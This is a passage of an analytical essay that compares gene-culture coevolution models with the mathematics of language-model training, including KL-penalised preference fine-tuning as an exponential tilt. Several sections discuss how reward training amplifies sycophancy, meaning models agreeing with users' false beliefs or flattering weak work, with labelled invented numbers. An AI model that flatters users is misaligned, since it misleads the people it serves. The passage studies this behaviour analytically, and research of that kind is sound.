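Rogers's own model gives genes very little control over learning. He imagines an animal, the snerdwump, whose genes determine only whether it learns for itself or copies. The environment has two possible states, and each of two behaviours suits one of them. Before any loss of fitness from learning, an animal has fitness $w_0 + b$ if its behaviour suits the environment and $w_0 - b$ if it does not. In each generation there is a probability $u$ of a disturbance, after which the two states are equally likely.

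Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but the effort reduces the benefit $b$ by a fraction $c$, so their fitness is $w_0 + b(1-c)$. Social learners copy a random member of the previous generation. Copying reduces the benefit by a fraction $s$, which is unrelated to the $s$ in the earlier recursion that stood for the loss of children.

What a social learner knows goes back, through a chain of copiers, to somebody who learned individually. If $p$ is now the share of social learners, the chance that this happened $\tau$ generations ago is $p^{\tau-1}(1-p)$. The information is still good if nothing has disturbed the environment since, which has probability $(1-u)^\tau$. After a disturbance it is right only half the time and so worth nothing on average. Adding up all the possible chain lengths gives a social learner's fitness:

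$$w_S = w_0 + b\,\frac{(1-s)(1-p)(1-u)}{1-p(1-u)}$$

Rogers plots this for $w_0 = b = 1$, $c = 0.9$, $u = 0.8$ and $s = 0$. Individual learners have a fitness of 1.1 whatever the others do. The first social learner has 1.2, because almost everyone available to copy has just examined the environment. If everyone copied, nobody would be examining it, and fitness would fall to 1.0. Social learning therefore spreads until the two kinds of learner do equally well, at

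$$\hat p = 1 - \frac{(1-c)\,u}{(1-u)(c-s)} = 1 - \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.56$$

At this point everyone has a fitness of 1.1, the same as before anyone copied. Early copiers gained, but the gain shrank as copying spread and the information in circulation grew older. Genetic selection has produced a capacity for culture without raising the population's fitness.

Rogers measures how well behaviour tracks the environment by the correlation $r$ between the two. If social learning can spread at all, which requires $(1-u)(1-s) > 1-c$, then

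$$r = \frac{1-c}{(1-u)(1-s)} = \frac{0.1}{0.2 \times 1} = 0.5$$

The numerator is the share of the benefit that individual learners keep, and the denominator is the share that an animal gets by copying one. A correlation of 0.5 means that 75 percent of the animals behave appropriately, whereas all of them did before social learning appeared. A theory that ignored culture would predict $r = 1$. Here it would explain $r^2$, or a quarter, of the variation in behaviour.

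Other values give very different results. The first row below is Rogers's case, and each of the others changes one value in it.

| Case | $c$ | $u$ | $s$ | Social learners | $r$ | Behaving appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers's values | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0 | 56% | 0.50 | 75% |
| Cheaper individual learning | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0 | 12% | 0.90 | 95% |
| Costlier copying | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% | 0.83 | 92% |
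| Slower environmental change | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0 | 99% | 0.11 | 56% |

The last row is surprising. Old information stays useful for longer in a stable environment, so most animals come to rely on it and hardly any check it. Rogers suggests that this could explain why theories that leave out culture accurately predict which foods the Aché of Paraguay pursue. The supply of each food changes quickly, so tradition is a poor guide. He expects such theories to do badly on hunting techniques, which are hard to work out alone and stay useful for a long time.

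The equilibrium also illustrates the limit on El Mouden and colleagues' result. Genes have stopped changing although cultural and genetic fitness are unrelated, because copiers choose at random and the genes cannot make them choose better. Rogers lists several things his model leaves out: successful animals being copied more often, learners favouring useful behaviour, animals improving what they have copied, and animals switching between copying and learning alone according to how good the information is. Any of these could let culture raise average fitness. He therefore concludes only that the restraint can be strong for one behaviour and negligible for another, even in the same species.

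### Small families

Low human fertility is the usual real-world example of culture overriding genetic selection. Over the past 200 years, people in very different societies have come to limit their families to about two children or fewer. Colleran (2016) reviews the explanations in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* and recommends treating the origin, spread and persistence of small families as separate problems.

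On the evidence so far, small families seem to be a genetic loss. Parents with fewer children can give each one more education and wealth, which would explain small families if those children then had enough children of their own to make up the loss. Colleran found no evidence that this ever happens. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) reports that the descendants of small families were better off but that there were fewer of them.

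Several of the models Colleran reviews resemble the recursion with teachers, except that the share of learning from non-parents can change. In a model by Ihara and Feldman, parents are slightly more likely to pass on a preference for education than the lack of one. As average education rises, children learn more from teachers and less from parents, and a preference for small families spreads. Kendal and colleagues found that such a preference can spread even against strong natural selection if people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to a norm of large families.

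There is less field evidence than theory. Alvergne and Stevens (2021), in *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, report that nobody has yet shown directly that people have smaller families because they copy prestigious people. Modern contraception often spreads slowly at first, which suggests that such copying is weak or absent early on. Later, as in rural Poland, a woman's community and social network predicted her fertility and contraceptive use better than her individual circumstances did. Alvergne and Stevens also note that most models treat a learned trait as permanent, although about one in five women who have used modern contraception stop using it while still wanting to avoid pregnancy.

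Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour responds to its advantages and disadvantages, argue instead that schooling pays so well in a modern economy that parents have fewer children and put more into each. Colleran stresses how hard it is to distinguish this account from the cultural one. A couple who imitate a rich neighbour's small family might be copying the rich in general, or might have judged correctly that small families help people become rich. The cultural models also usually assume that high-status people have fewer children, without explaining how that pattern began.

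Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled whether low fertility can last when it results from lifestyles that people take up under the influence of parents and others. In their first model, described by Colleran, 80 percent of people start with a preference that makes them open to a low-fertility lifestyle, and children reliably inherit their parents' preferences. Fertility falls as the lifestyle spreads, but people who prefer large families have more children, who share that preference, and they eventually outnumber the rest. In the second model, new lifestyles keep appearing and people have several preferences that affect family size. Someone who inherited resistance to one lifestyle may be open to the next, so fertility can stay low as long as new lifestyles keep appearing.

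The takeover depends on how reliably children inherit the preference. Suppose, as an invented example, that women who want large families have 1.5 daughters on average, and 40 percent of those daughters choose small families. Each woman who wants a large family is then replaced by 0.9 women like her. If women with small families have 0.8 daughters, who all choose small families too, the population settles at six women with small families for every one with a large family, and shrinks by a tenth each generation. Low fertility lasts in this example even though no new lifestyles appear.

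The measured inheritance of family size is consistent with either outcome. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* confirms a link between parents' and children's family size in France, but after allowing for social and economic differences, the link was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. Most earlier studies of developed countries had found the link stable or growing, and Kolk and colleagues relied on that trend.

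We can learn little about the genetic leash from this case. Two hundred years is about seven generations, far too short to reach the equilibrium that El Mouden and colleagues describe. In Kolk and colleagues' first model, the restraint requires no genetic change, because preferences learned from parents produce it when people who hold those preferences have more children.

### Selection or transformation

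The restraint described so far comes from selection on who copies what. Genes could also restrain culture through the transmission part of the Price equation, if people reliably alter what they learn in ways that suit evolved preferences. How much this matters depends on whether cultural change comes mainly from choosing between variants or from changing them, which is disputed.

Nettle uses simulated songs to make the case for transformation. Each of 1,000 singers learns from five singers of the previous generation, and songs vary in predictability. In one simulation, learners prefer teachers with predictable songs and copy them without bias. In another, they choose teachers at random but forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious. In a third, they prefer virtuosos with unpredictable songs but simplify what they learn. Over 20 generations, songs become more predictable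 in all three, with curves that look almost identical. Selection caused the change in the first simulation and opposed it in the third, so it is impossible to infer the cause from the trend alone.

Laboratory studies suggest that transformation is strong. In a transmission chain, each person reproduces the previous person's version of a story or rhythm. Everyone has exactly one successor, so there is no selection. Nettle reports that the material still changes quickly and in consistent directions, and that it develops features of real languages and music, such as regular grammar and common rhythmic patterns.

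Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, accept that selection models have brought substantial progress, but object that the models leave out how people construct what they learn. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, adds that people take up culture through argument, deliberate communication and selective trust, which may not serve to reproduce ideas faithfully. Nettle raises a related problem with fitness. If two people revise a theory by exchanging drafts, neither is simply the other's ancestor, and their cultural descendants cannot be clearly counted. Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, reformulates the Price equation for cases where ancestry is a matter of degree, but researchers would still have to measure that degree.

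The best argument for selection concerns things that no one person could reconstruct. Boyd and Richerson trace the ship's compass from Chinese diviners' polished magnetic spoons, through needles floating in water, to a card with 32 points and a liquid-filled case that steadied it. Each innovator added a little, and sailors and makers kept what worked. People do alter what they learn, but someone given driftwood and sealskin would almost certainly fail to build a kayak, however much their evolved psychology helped. Short laboratory chains show what happens to material that one person can largely rebuild, so they are weaker evidence about technology that takes centuries to accumulate.

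Some experiments have measured both processes. Eriksson and Coultas, whose work Nettle describes, let participants choose which stories to read, then compared what they had read with what they passed on. Disgusting content was favoured both when participants chose stories and when they passed them on. Acerbi and Mesoudi treat baby names as a clear case of selection, since parents mostly choose from existing names. They add that whether something counts as selection can depend on the level of detail examined. For example, a tale may survive as a recognisable whole while its wording changes at every telling.

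Transformation can restrain culture without any new genetic change. In the earlier case, a costly variant is at 80 percent, and 8 percent of those who learn it switch to the alternative. The selection part of the Price equation is zero at that frequency, and the transmission part is −0.08 × 0.8, or −0.064, so the variant falls to 73.6 percent in one generation. A gene for refusing it would take many generations to become common. If people switch because of preferences that genetic selection shaped long ago, Nettle would credit that earlier selection with the improvement, rather than culture.

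### When a conflict lasts

If avoiding a harmful cultural variant also does harm, genetic selection can limit the conflict without ending it, and the variant can survive indefinitely. Suppose a gene that makes people refuse the variant also makes them suspicious of useful lessons, so that they have 3 percent fewer children. People with the variant have 20 percent fewer. If 10 percent of people without the gene have the variant, their average loss is only 2 percent, so the gene cannot spread and the conflict remains. If 80 percent have it, their average loss is 16 percent and the gene spreads. The gene stops spreading once only 15 percent of the people without it have the variant, because their average loss is then also 3 percent.

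If people lose no genetic fitness by refusing a cultural variant, any one variant that lowers fitness is only temporary, and the conflict lasts only if new variants keep arriving before genes have adjusted to the old ones. A gene that helps people refuse one variant may do nothing against the next. Genes that make people more cautious about learning in general would work against all of them, but they are the most likely to lower fitness themselves.

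In either case, the variant also disappears if too many of those who learn it switch to the alternative. When 30 percent of learning comes from teachers, the limit is about 1 percent. When 40 percent does, the variant can survive until about 7 percent switch.

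## The mathematics that selection and training share

In models of cultural evolution, selection multiplies each variant's frequency by its fitness, then rescales the frequencies so that they still add up to one. Under ideal conditions, filtering a language model's training text and rewarding its answers change probabilities in the same way.

### Selection and Bayes's rule

The replicator equation is the general form of this calculation. If a share $q_i$ of a population has variant $i$, and that variant has fitness $w_i$, its share after one round of selection is

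$$q_i' = \frac{q_i\,w_i}{\bar w}, \qquad \bar w = \sum_j q_j w_j$$

The parental part of the recursion for learning from teachers is an example, with fitness $1-s$ for the costly variant and 1 for the alternative. When there are two variants, dividing one equation by the other removes the average:

$$\frac{q_1'}{q_2'} = \frac{q_1}{q_2} \times \frac{w_1}{w_2}$$

Selection multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two variants' fitnesses. It therefore adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The log-odds are zero when both variants are equally common.

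Bayes's rule updates the probability of a hypothesis given evidence. It multiplies the earlier probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and then rescales. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80 percent or 40 percent of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely. A single head moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 in favour of 80 percent. One generation of selection would have the same effect on two equally common variants if one left twice as many offspring as the other. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, points out that Bayes's rule has the same form as the equation for selection, with hypotheses as the variants and likelihood as their fitness.

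For an 1877 lecture on heredity, Francis Galton built a device that shows the match physically. Beads in the top compartment represent the spread of a trait among parents. They fall past a divider shaped like the fitness curve, which diverts some out of sight, and the rest settle into the distribution for the next generation. Campbell (2016) recounts in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* that statisticians now use the same device to teach Bayes's theorem.

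Campbell concludes that natural selection is a process of inference. Steven Frank, whose work Campbell builds on, had earlier remarked that the analogy between selection and inference had contributed little to understanding selection. But Shalizi used it in statistics to find his theorems about how Bayesian learning behaves when every available hypothesis is wrong.

The match covers only selection, because Bayes's rule never produces a new hypothesis. It also doesn't always hold for selection, since fitness can depend on how common a variant is, while the likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how probable it already is. This dependence kept the costly trait at 10 percent in the example with teachers. If fitness is constant, every round multiplies the odds by the same factor and the fittest variant eventually takes over.

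### Reward with a penalty for change

Preference fine-tuning rewards answers that raters like, and a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

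Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $x$, $\pi(x)$ is the fine-tuned model's, and $r(x)$ is the reward. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that difference.

Without the penalty, the model would score best by always giving the answer with the highest reward. This would be true even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. In practice, training on reward alone tends to make text repetitive and less fluent. With the penalty, the best distribution is

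$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. This is the exponential tilt. To see why it is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta\log Z$, and substitute this into the objective. The starting distribution cancels, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$$

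The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The tilt is a replicator equation in which each answer has fitness $e^{r/\beta}$. Halving $\beta$ has the same effect as applying the original tilt twice. Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as Bayes's rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. A filter fits the same pattern because it multiplies the probability of acceptable text by one and the probability of unacceptable text by zero.

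In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply the tilt to agreement with users' false beliefs. They prove that the change in any behaviour from the starting model to the optimum equals its covariance with $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ across the starting model's answers. This covariance is the selection part of the Price equation, and the transmission part is zero.

They also tested whether reward predicts the direction of change. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where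 it had the higher average reward and less common on the others. Choosing the highest-scoring answer doesn't change the model's weights, so this test confirms the effect of selection but doesn't show how closely fine-tuning follows the tilt.

### Force, metric and bias

The tilt gives the endpoint of ideal training. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes the individual steps instead. He starts from the Price equation's division of change into selection and transmission, adds noise, and arrives at

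$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

In a population, $\bar\theta$ is a list of average traits. The force $\mathbf{f}$ measures how steeply fitness rises with each trait, and the metric $\mathbf{M}$ converts $\mathbf{f}$ into movement. For a single trait, $\mathbf{M}$ is the variance, so a trait with a variance of 4 and a fitness slope of 0.1 moves by 0.4, while a trait that doesn't vary doesn't change. For several traits, $\mathbf{M}$ is a table of variances and covariances, so if taller plants tend to have larger leaves, selection for height also makes leaves larger.

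The bias $\mathbf{b}$ comes from the transmission term of the Price equation and covers changes in the values themselves rather than in how common they are. In machine learning, it includes momentum, which carries a parameter further in the direction of its recent steps, and rules that pull parameters towards preset values. The noise $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ averages to zero and includes the error from estimating a slope on a random batch of examples.

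A language model has one set of parameters, not a population of them. To cover this case, Frank imagines a population whose members become more and more alike. The slope across the population becomes the gradient, the direction in which performance improves fastest at a single point. The covariances shrink to zero, so the algorithm has to supply its own metric for scaling the slopes. Plain gradient descent multiplies every slope by the same step size, while Newton's method takes smaller steps where the slope changes quickly.

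Frank presents the equation as a way of dividing up change, so no experiment could refute it. It is useful for comparing processes, and here it shows that selection needs existing variation, whereas gradient descent can change a parameter that has only ever had one value. Reinforcement learning still needs variation among the model's answers, as in the example about Sydney.

### The stages as factors

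Matching each training stage to a part of this mathematics is again an inference. Pretraining corresponds to copying, which would change no frequencies if the learner reproduced the proportions in the text perfectly. A real learner may reproduce some patterns more readily than others, and these biases belong in the transmission term of the Price equation. Data curation selects among texts, and preference fine-tuning selects among answers.

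Some direct evidence supports treating fine-tuning as selection. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can match different problems to different strategies from the pretraining data, and that this matching sometimes contributes more than improvements in the strategies themselves.

For two kinds of answer, A and B, let $k$ be the share of each that a filter keeps, and let $c$ be the learner's own bias in reproducing it. If every answer of the same kind earns the same reward, the final log-odds of A are

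$$\log\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} = \log\frac{q_A}{q_B} + \log\frac{k_A}{k_B} + \log\frac{c_A}{c_B} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

Each stage contributes one term to the sum. The factors multiply because each stage works on what the previous one produced. But in the model of learning from teachers, each person copies either a parent or a teacher, so the recursion averages the two results. The order of the stages' terms does not affect their sum, although Korbak found that human feedback tends to work better when it is used from the start of pretraining than in fine-tuning alone.

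This example returns to a model's tendency to agree with its users, using invented numbers. Suppose users submit weak essays that they believe are good. A candid answer points out the faults, while a flattering one agrees that the essay is good. In the raw text, candid answers outnumber flattering ones by 3 to 1. A quality filter keeps 90 percent of the candid answers and 60 percent of the flattering ones, and the learner has no bias of its own. Raters then give flattering answers a reward 0.5 higher than candid ones, and $\beta$ is 0.25.

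| Stage | Factor for candour | Candid to flattering | Log-odds of candour | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | – | 3 : 1 | 1.10 | 25% |
| After the filter | 1.5 | 4.5 : 1 | 1.50 | 18% |
| After preference fine-tuning | 1/7.4 | 0.61 : 1 | −0.50 | 62% |

The reward difference divided by $\beta$ is 2, and $e^2$ is about 7.4, so fine-tuning outweighs the raw text and the filter together. With the same raters, 38 percent of answers would be flattering at a $\beta$ of 0.5, and 97 percent at a $\beta$ of 0.1. Raters' preferences alone are therefore not enough to predict which disposition prevails. If $\beta$ stayed at 0.25, the filter would have to keep only 37 percent of the flattering text to bring the final share of flattering answers down to half.

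A filter that removed all flattering text would reduce the odds of flattery to zero, and no finite reward could raise them again. Real models give almost every answer some probability, but reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the model never happens to write. Reflection AI ran into this problem when it wanted its model Beam to admit when it didn't know something. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam rarely declined to answer at first, so the developers fine-tuned it on a set of examples, about two-thirds of which demonstrated declining to answer. This gave reinforcement learning something to reward.

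The assumption that all flattering answers earn the same reward also matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95 percent of them score 0.2 below candid answers and the other 5 percent score 1 above. On average, flattery scores 0.14 lower. With $\beta$ at 2, flattery becomes slightly less common, but with $\beta$ at 0.25, its odds rise by a factor of about 3.2, because the tilt gives so much weight to the few high-scoring answers. Average reward can therefore be a poor guide when the tilt is strong, a point Shapira and colleagues make with their own counterexample.

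### How gradient steps differ from selection

Training changes a model by gradient steps, which follow the replicator equation only approximately. For example, a model might choose between two answers, with a separate adjustable score for each. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The better answer has probability $p$ and earns a reward higher by $g$. In the continuous form of the replicator equation, the better answer's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise at the constant rate $g$.

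Under ordinary gradient steps, a small increase in the better answer's score raises the average reward by $p(1-p)g$ per unit, and the same increase in the other score lowers it by as much. Training moves the two scores apart in proportion, so the log-odds rise at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2p(1-p)\,g$$

multiplied by the step size. At $p = 0.5$ the factor $2p(1-p)$ is 0.5, but at $p = 0.01$ it is about 0.02, so the log-odds rise 25 times more slowly. If the two rules ran at the same speed at even odds, gradient steps would take about six times as long to bring an answer from 1 percent to 50 percent. If training stops early, an answer that earlier stages made rare may stay much rarer than the tilt predicts.

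*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that natural gradient ascent, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores, gives the replicator equation exactly. This method also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers. Ordinary gradient ascent doesn't, because the more common answer gains more while the model is still moving away from worse answers.

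*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) describes a similar problem in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Many sequences of steps can produce the same answer and so earn the same reward. Training reinforces whichever sequences the model happens to try, so the model tries those more often. Ahmadi and colleagues instead trained a model towards the exponential tilt itself. Of the three methods they compared directly, only theirs improved on the starting model in every combination of four benchmarks and two answer lengths.

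Reflection AI used the equation with the factor $2p(1-p)$ to forecast how Beam would change during reinforcement learning. At the start of a run, the developers measured how common a behaviour was and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. They used one completed run to estimate a single constant for the speed of learning, then reused it for the other runs. The equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions, and the developers used such forecasts to design measures against unnecessary formatting.

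A related equation predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. A forecast based only on the model's best result in several attempts had a correlation of 0.46. This is good evidence that the mathematics of selection can describe real fine-tuning. However, all the runs came from one company, and the correlation is for gains in reward, which can hide changes in particular dispositions.

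### The target and the trained model

Fine-tuning rarely reaches the exponential tilt. Korbak and colleagues point out that possibly no setting of a model's weights produces the tilted distribution. They therefore distinguish choosing a reward that misrepresents people's preferences from failing to reach the distribution that the reward implies. If developers drop the KL penalty, as the Olmo team did for reinforcement learning, the only optimum is to give the highest-scoring answers every time. How far the model moves towards that optimum then depends on how long training lasts.

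One experimental result suggests that training may pass through a series of increasingly strong tilts. Korbak and colleagues cite an experiment in which average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and they say that the Bayesian view has yet to explain this. The tilt gives the same relation if the starting model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. It then raises average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and produces a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, so the gain in reward is $\sigma$ times the square root of twice the divergence. However, other training paths might produce the same curve.

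Language model training departs most from the replicator equation because all answers share the same parameters. In the equation, a variant's growth depends only on its own fitness and the average, whereas in a language model every training example can affect every answer. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) writes the change in any token's probability as a weighted sum of contributions from the training samples, with larger weights for samples that the model processes in a similar way. Training can therefore change answers to questions that were not scored at any stage.

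Frank's metric can describe this spillover, much as it describes the larger leaves that come from selecting tall plants. But a biologist can measure how height and leaf size vary together before selection begins, while developers often discover a connection between two behaviours only after training. Reflection AI trained Beam on some tasks in which a simulated user left out necessary information, so the model had to ask for it. Beam then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation, and the developers added penalties to reduce them.

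Spillover can spread a disposition that the individual comparisons don't appear to test. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers gave a model an instruction meant to bring out sycophancy, then picked pairs from an existing preference dataset in which the instruction made the model lean further towards the preferred answer. Other models trained on these pairs became more sycophantic than models trained on randomly chosen pairs, even though the researchers had cut every answer to 20 tokens. Someone who calculated the log-odds from what raters appeared to reward in each pair would have missed the effect.

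## How training in stages differs from genes and culture evolving together

The equations of selection can describe a single stage of training fairly well, but gene-culture models also assume that two processes keep responding to each other. Within one training run, pretraining can't respond to fine-tuning because it ends before fine-tuning starts. Critics of evolutionary comparisons usually point out instead that training has no population of competing organisms, that its steps are directed, and that pretraining may resemble learning more than evolution.

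### One network instead of a population

Natural selection needs organisms that differ from one another, but a training run has one set of weights. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) argue that training a language model is still evolution, with all possible parameter settings as the population and each gradient step as a small mutation. This argument is weak because parameter settings that no model ever has can't compete or leave descendants.

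A better answer comes from Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. They analysed a procedure that changes every weight of one network by a small random amount, with variance $\sigma^2$, and measures the resulting change in loss, $\Delta U$. The procedure keeps the new weights with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{-\beta\,\Delta U}\right)$$

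and otherwise returns to the old ones. It always keeps an improvement, and it keeps a harmful change less often the more the loss rises. Here $\beta$ sets how strict the filter is. In the limit of very small mutations, the weights $x$ follow gradient descent with added noise:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U(x) + \text{noise}$$

The mutations have no preferred direction, since for every one that would lower the loss slightly, an equally likely opposite one would raise it. The filter rejects more of the harmful mutations, so the loss falls on average. In simulations of shallow and deep networks, Whitelam and colleagues found that the match with gradient descent can also hold for mutations of finite size.

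The missing population and the directed steps therefore do not make training different in kind from mutation and selection, but they do make a large difference to speed. If the procedure accepts only mutations that don't raise the loss, the equations give an average downhill movement of about $0.4\sigma$ per step, however many weights there are. The random movement grows with the square root of the number of weights and is more than 50,000 times larger for a billion weights. The result also has a narrow scope. Whitelam and colleagues note that methods in which networks exchange information or mutate their structure do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

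Directed steps fit the cultural half of the theory more easily, because guided variation is already directed. The lack of a population matters more for stable mixtures. In the example with teachers, mixtures were stable because each variant did better when it was rare, and a fixed reward has no such effect. A KL penalty can still keep a mixture of answers stable, since each further increase in an answer's probability adds more to the penalty than the last.

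### Evolution or learning

If one training stage has to stand for the genes, pretraining is the obvious candidate. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "crappy evolution" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He meant that it is a practical way to give a model built-in knowledge and ability before reinforcement learning begins. He also stressed that models learn by imitating what people have put online, not by evolution.

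Patel objected that evolution gives an animal a way of acquiring knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Human DNA is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, whereas a model's weights are its brain. Karpathy replied that pretraining both stores facts and builds the circuits that let a model learn from examples in its prompt.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in a later interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that pretraining falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning. He reasoned that models start from random weights and need trillions of words, while a newborn's brain already has regions wired to particular inputs and outputs, and nobody hears that many words. He put reinforcement learning in the same place, which makes it hard to treat one stage as the genes and the other as the culture.

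Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro base part of their case on scale. They estimate that a person would need about 2,855 years of continuous reading to get through the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. This shows that the model learned inefficiently, but it still learned. More usefully, they compare a model's architecture, which engineers fix before training, to a genome, because it limits what the model can easily learn. If the architecture is the genome, then every stage of training is learning, and a conflict between stages is a conflict between earlier and later lessons, which Boyd and Richerson also allowed for.

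The size of the genome could affect which dispositions emerge. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, written to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that natural selection favoured simple solutions because its results had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. Our ancestors gained from looking like good friends, and genes that made them real friends were a compact way to achieve this. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly and can store an enormous number of separate conversational patterns. If that is right, a model can satisfy one training stage in some contexts and another stage elsewhere more easily than an animal could with genes alone, although training on some answers also changes others, which makes this harder.

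*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* summarises Pope's argument that human evolution provides no evidence about whether AI abilities will suddenly jump. On Pope's account, human abilities grew so fast because culture let people pass on part of what they had learned during their lives, which had previously been lost when they died. His argument is about a forecast and would not affect a model of conflicting objectives. But it draws attention to the fact that a child has to relearn what its parents knew, whereas fine-tuning starts with everything that pretraining left in the weights.

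Defenders of evolutionary analogies focus instead on how genes shape learning. Genes can't control an animal's behaviour from moment to moment, but they build a brain that finds some things rewarding, and the animal learns to pursue those. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this in 1991. Their creatures inherited one network that chose actions and another that rated situations as good or bad. Only the first network changed during a creature's life, and it was trained on the second's ratings. If the second network rated being near predators as good, the creature could therefore get steadily better at approaching them.

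A reward model plays much the same role as the inherited judge, so this is a fair warning about badly chosen rewards. However, the judges improved over many generations because creatures with poor ones tended to die. The nearest counterpart in AI is developers revising their rewards between training runs, so we can learn little from the comparison about how the stages of a single run interact.

A gene-culture model needs two sources of behaviour, shaped by different scores. Training has two such sources, whether or not pretraining counts as evolution. A gene-culture model also needs a rule for when each source can change.

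### Mutual adjustment and a single pass

In the 1976 game between genes and culture, each side can respond to the other's latest change. An illustration like the earlier one, again with invented numbers, shows how much depends on this. The behaviour is still the sum of two contributions,

$$z = g + c$$

where $g$ comes from the earlier stage and $c$ from the later one. The earlier stage favours $z = 0$ and the later stage favours $z = 1$. Each also loses 0.5 times the square of its own contribution, so their scores are

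$$S_1 = -z^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}g^2 \qquad\qquad S_2 = -(z-1)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2$$

The cost on $c$ is a simple stand-in for a KL penalty. To find the best contribution for each stage, set the slope of its score to zero while holding the other contribution fixed:

$$-2(g+c) - g = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; g = -\tfrac{2}{3}c \qquad\qquad -2(g+c-1) - c = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; c = \tfrac{2}{3}(1-g)$$

If the two stages keep adjusting to each other, they stop only where both equations hold. Substituting the second into the first gives $g = -\tfrac{4}{9}(1-g)$, so $g = -0.8$, $c = 1.2$ and $z = 0.4$.

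In a single pass, the earlier stage finishes while $c$ is still zero, so its optimum is $g = 0$. The later stage then sets $c = 2/3$, and training ends with $z = 2/3$ after the first round of the mutual adjustment. If the earlier stage ran again, it would move $g$ to −0.44, the later stage would then move $c$ to 0.96, and the two would keep moving in opposite directions by smaller and smaller amounts.

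In the mutually adjusted system, contributions of −0.8 and 1.2 mostly cancel, so its behaviour looks like a mild compromise. Both stages also score worse than in a single pass. The earlier stage scores −0.48 instead of −0.44, and the later stage scores −1.08 instead of −0.33.

Suppose that $c$ disappears in some context, such as an unusual kind of prompt on which fine-tuning has no effect. After a single pass, the behaviour returns to 0, which the earlier stage favoured. After mutual adjustment, it drops to −0.8, which neither stage favoured. Even if only half of $c$ disappears, the behaviour is 0.33 after a single pass and −0.2 after mutual adjustment.

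The hidden contributions grow as the penalty on them shrinks. If each stage's penalty is only 0.1 times the square of its contribution, mutual adjustment settles at $g = -4.76$ and $c = 5.24$. The behaviour is then 0.48, hardly different from before, but removing $c$ would change it to −4.76. In a single pass with the same penalty, $g$ stays at 0 and $c$ is 0.91.

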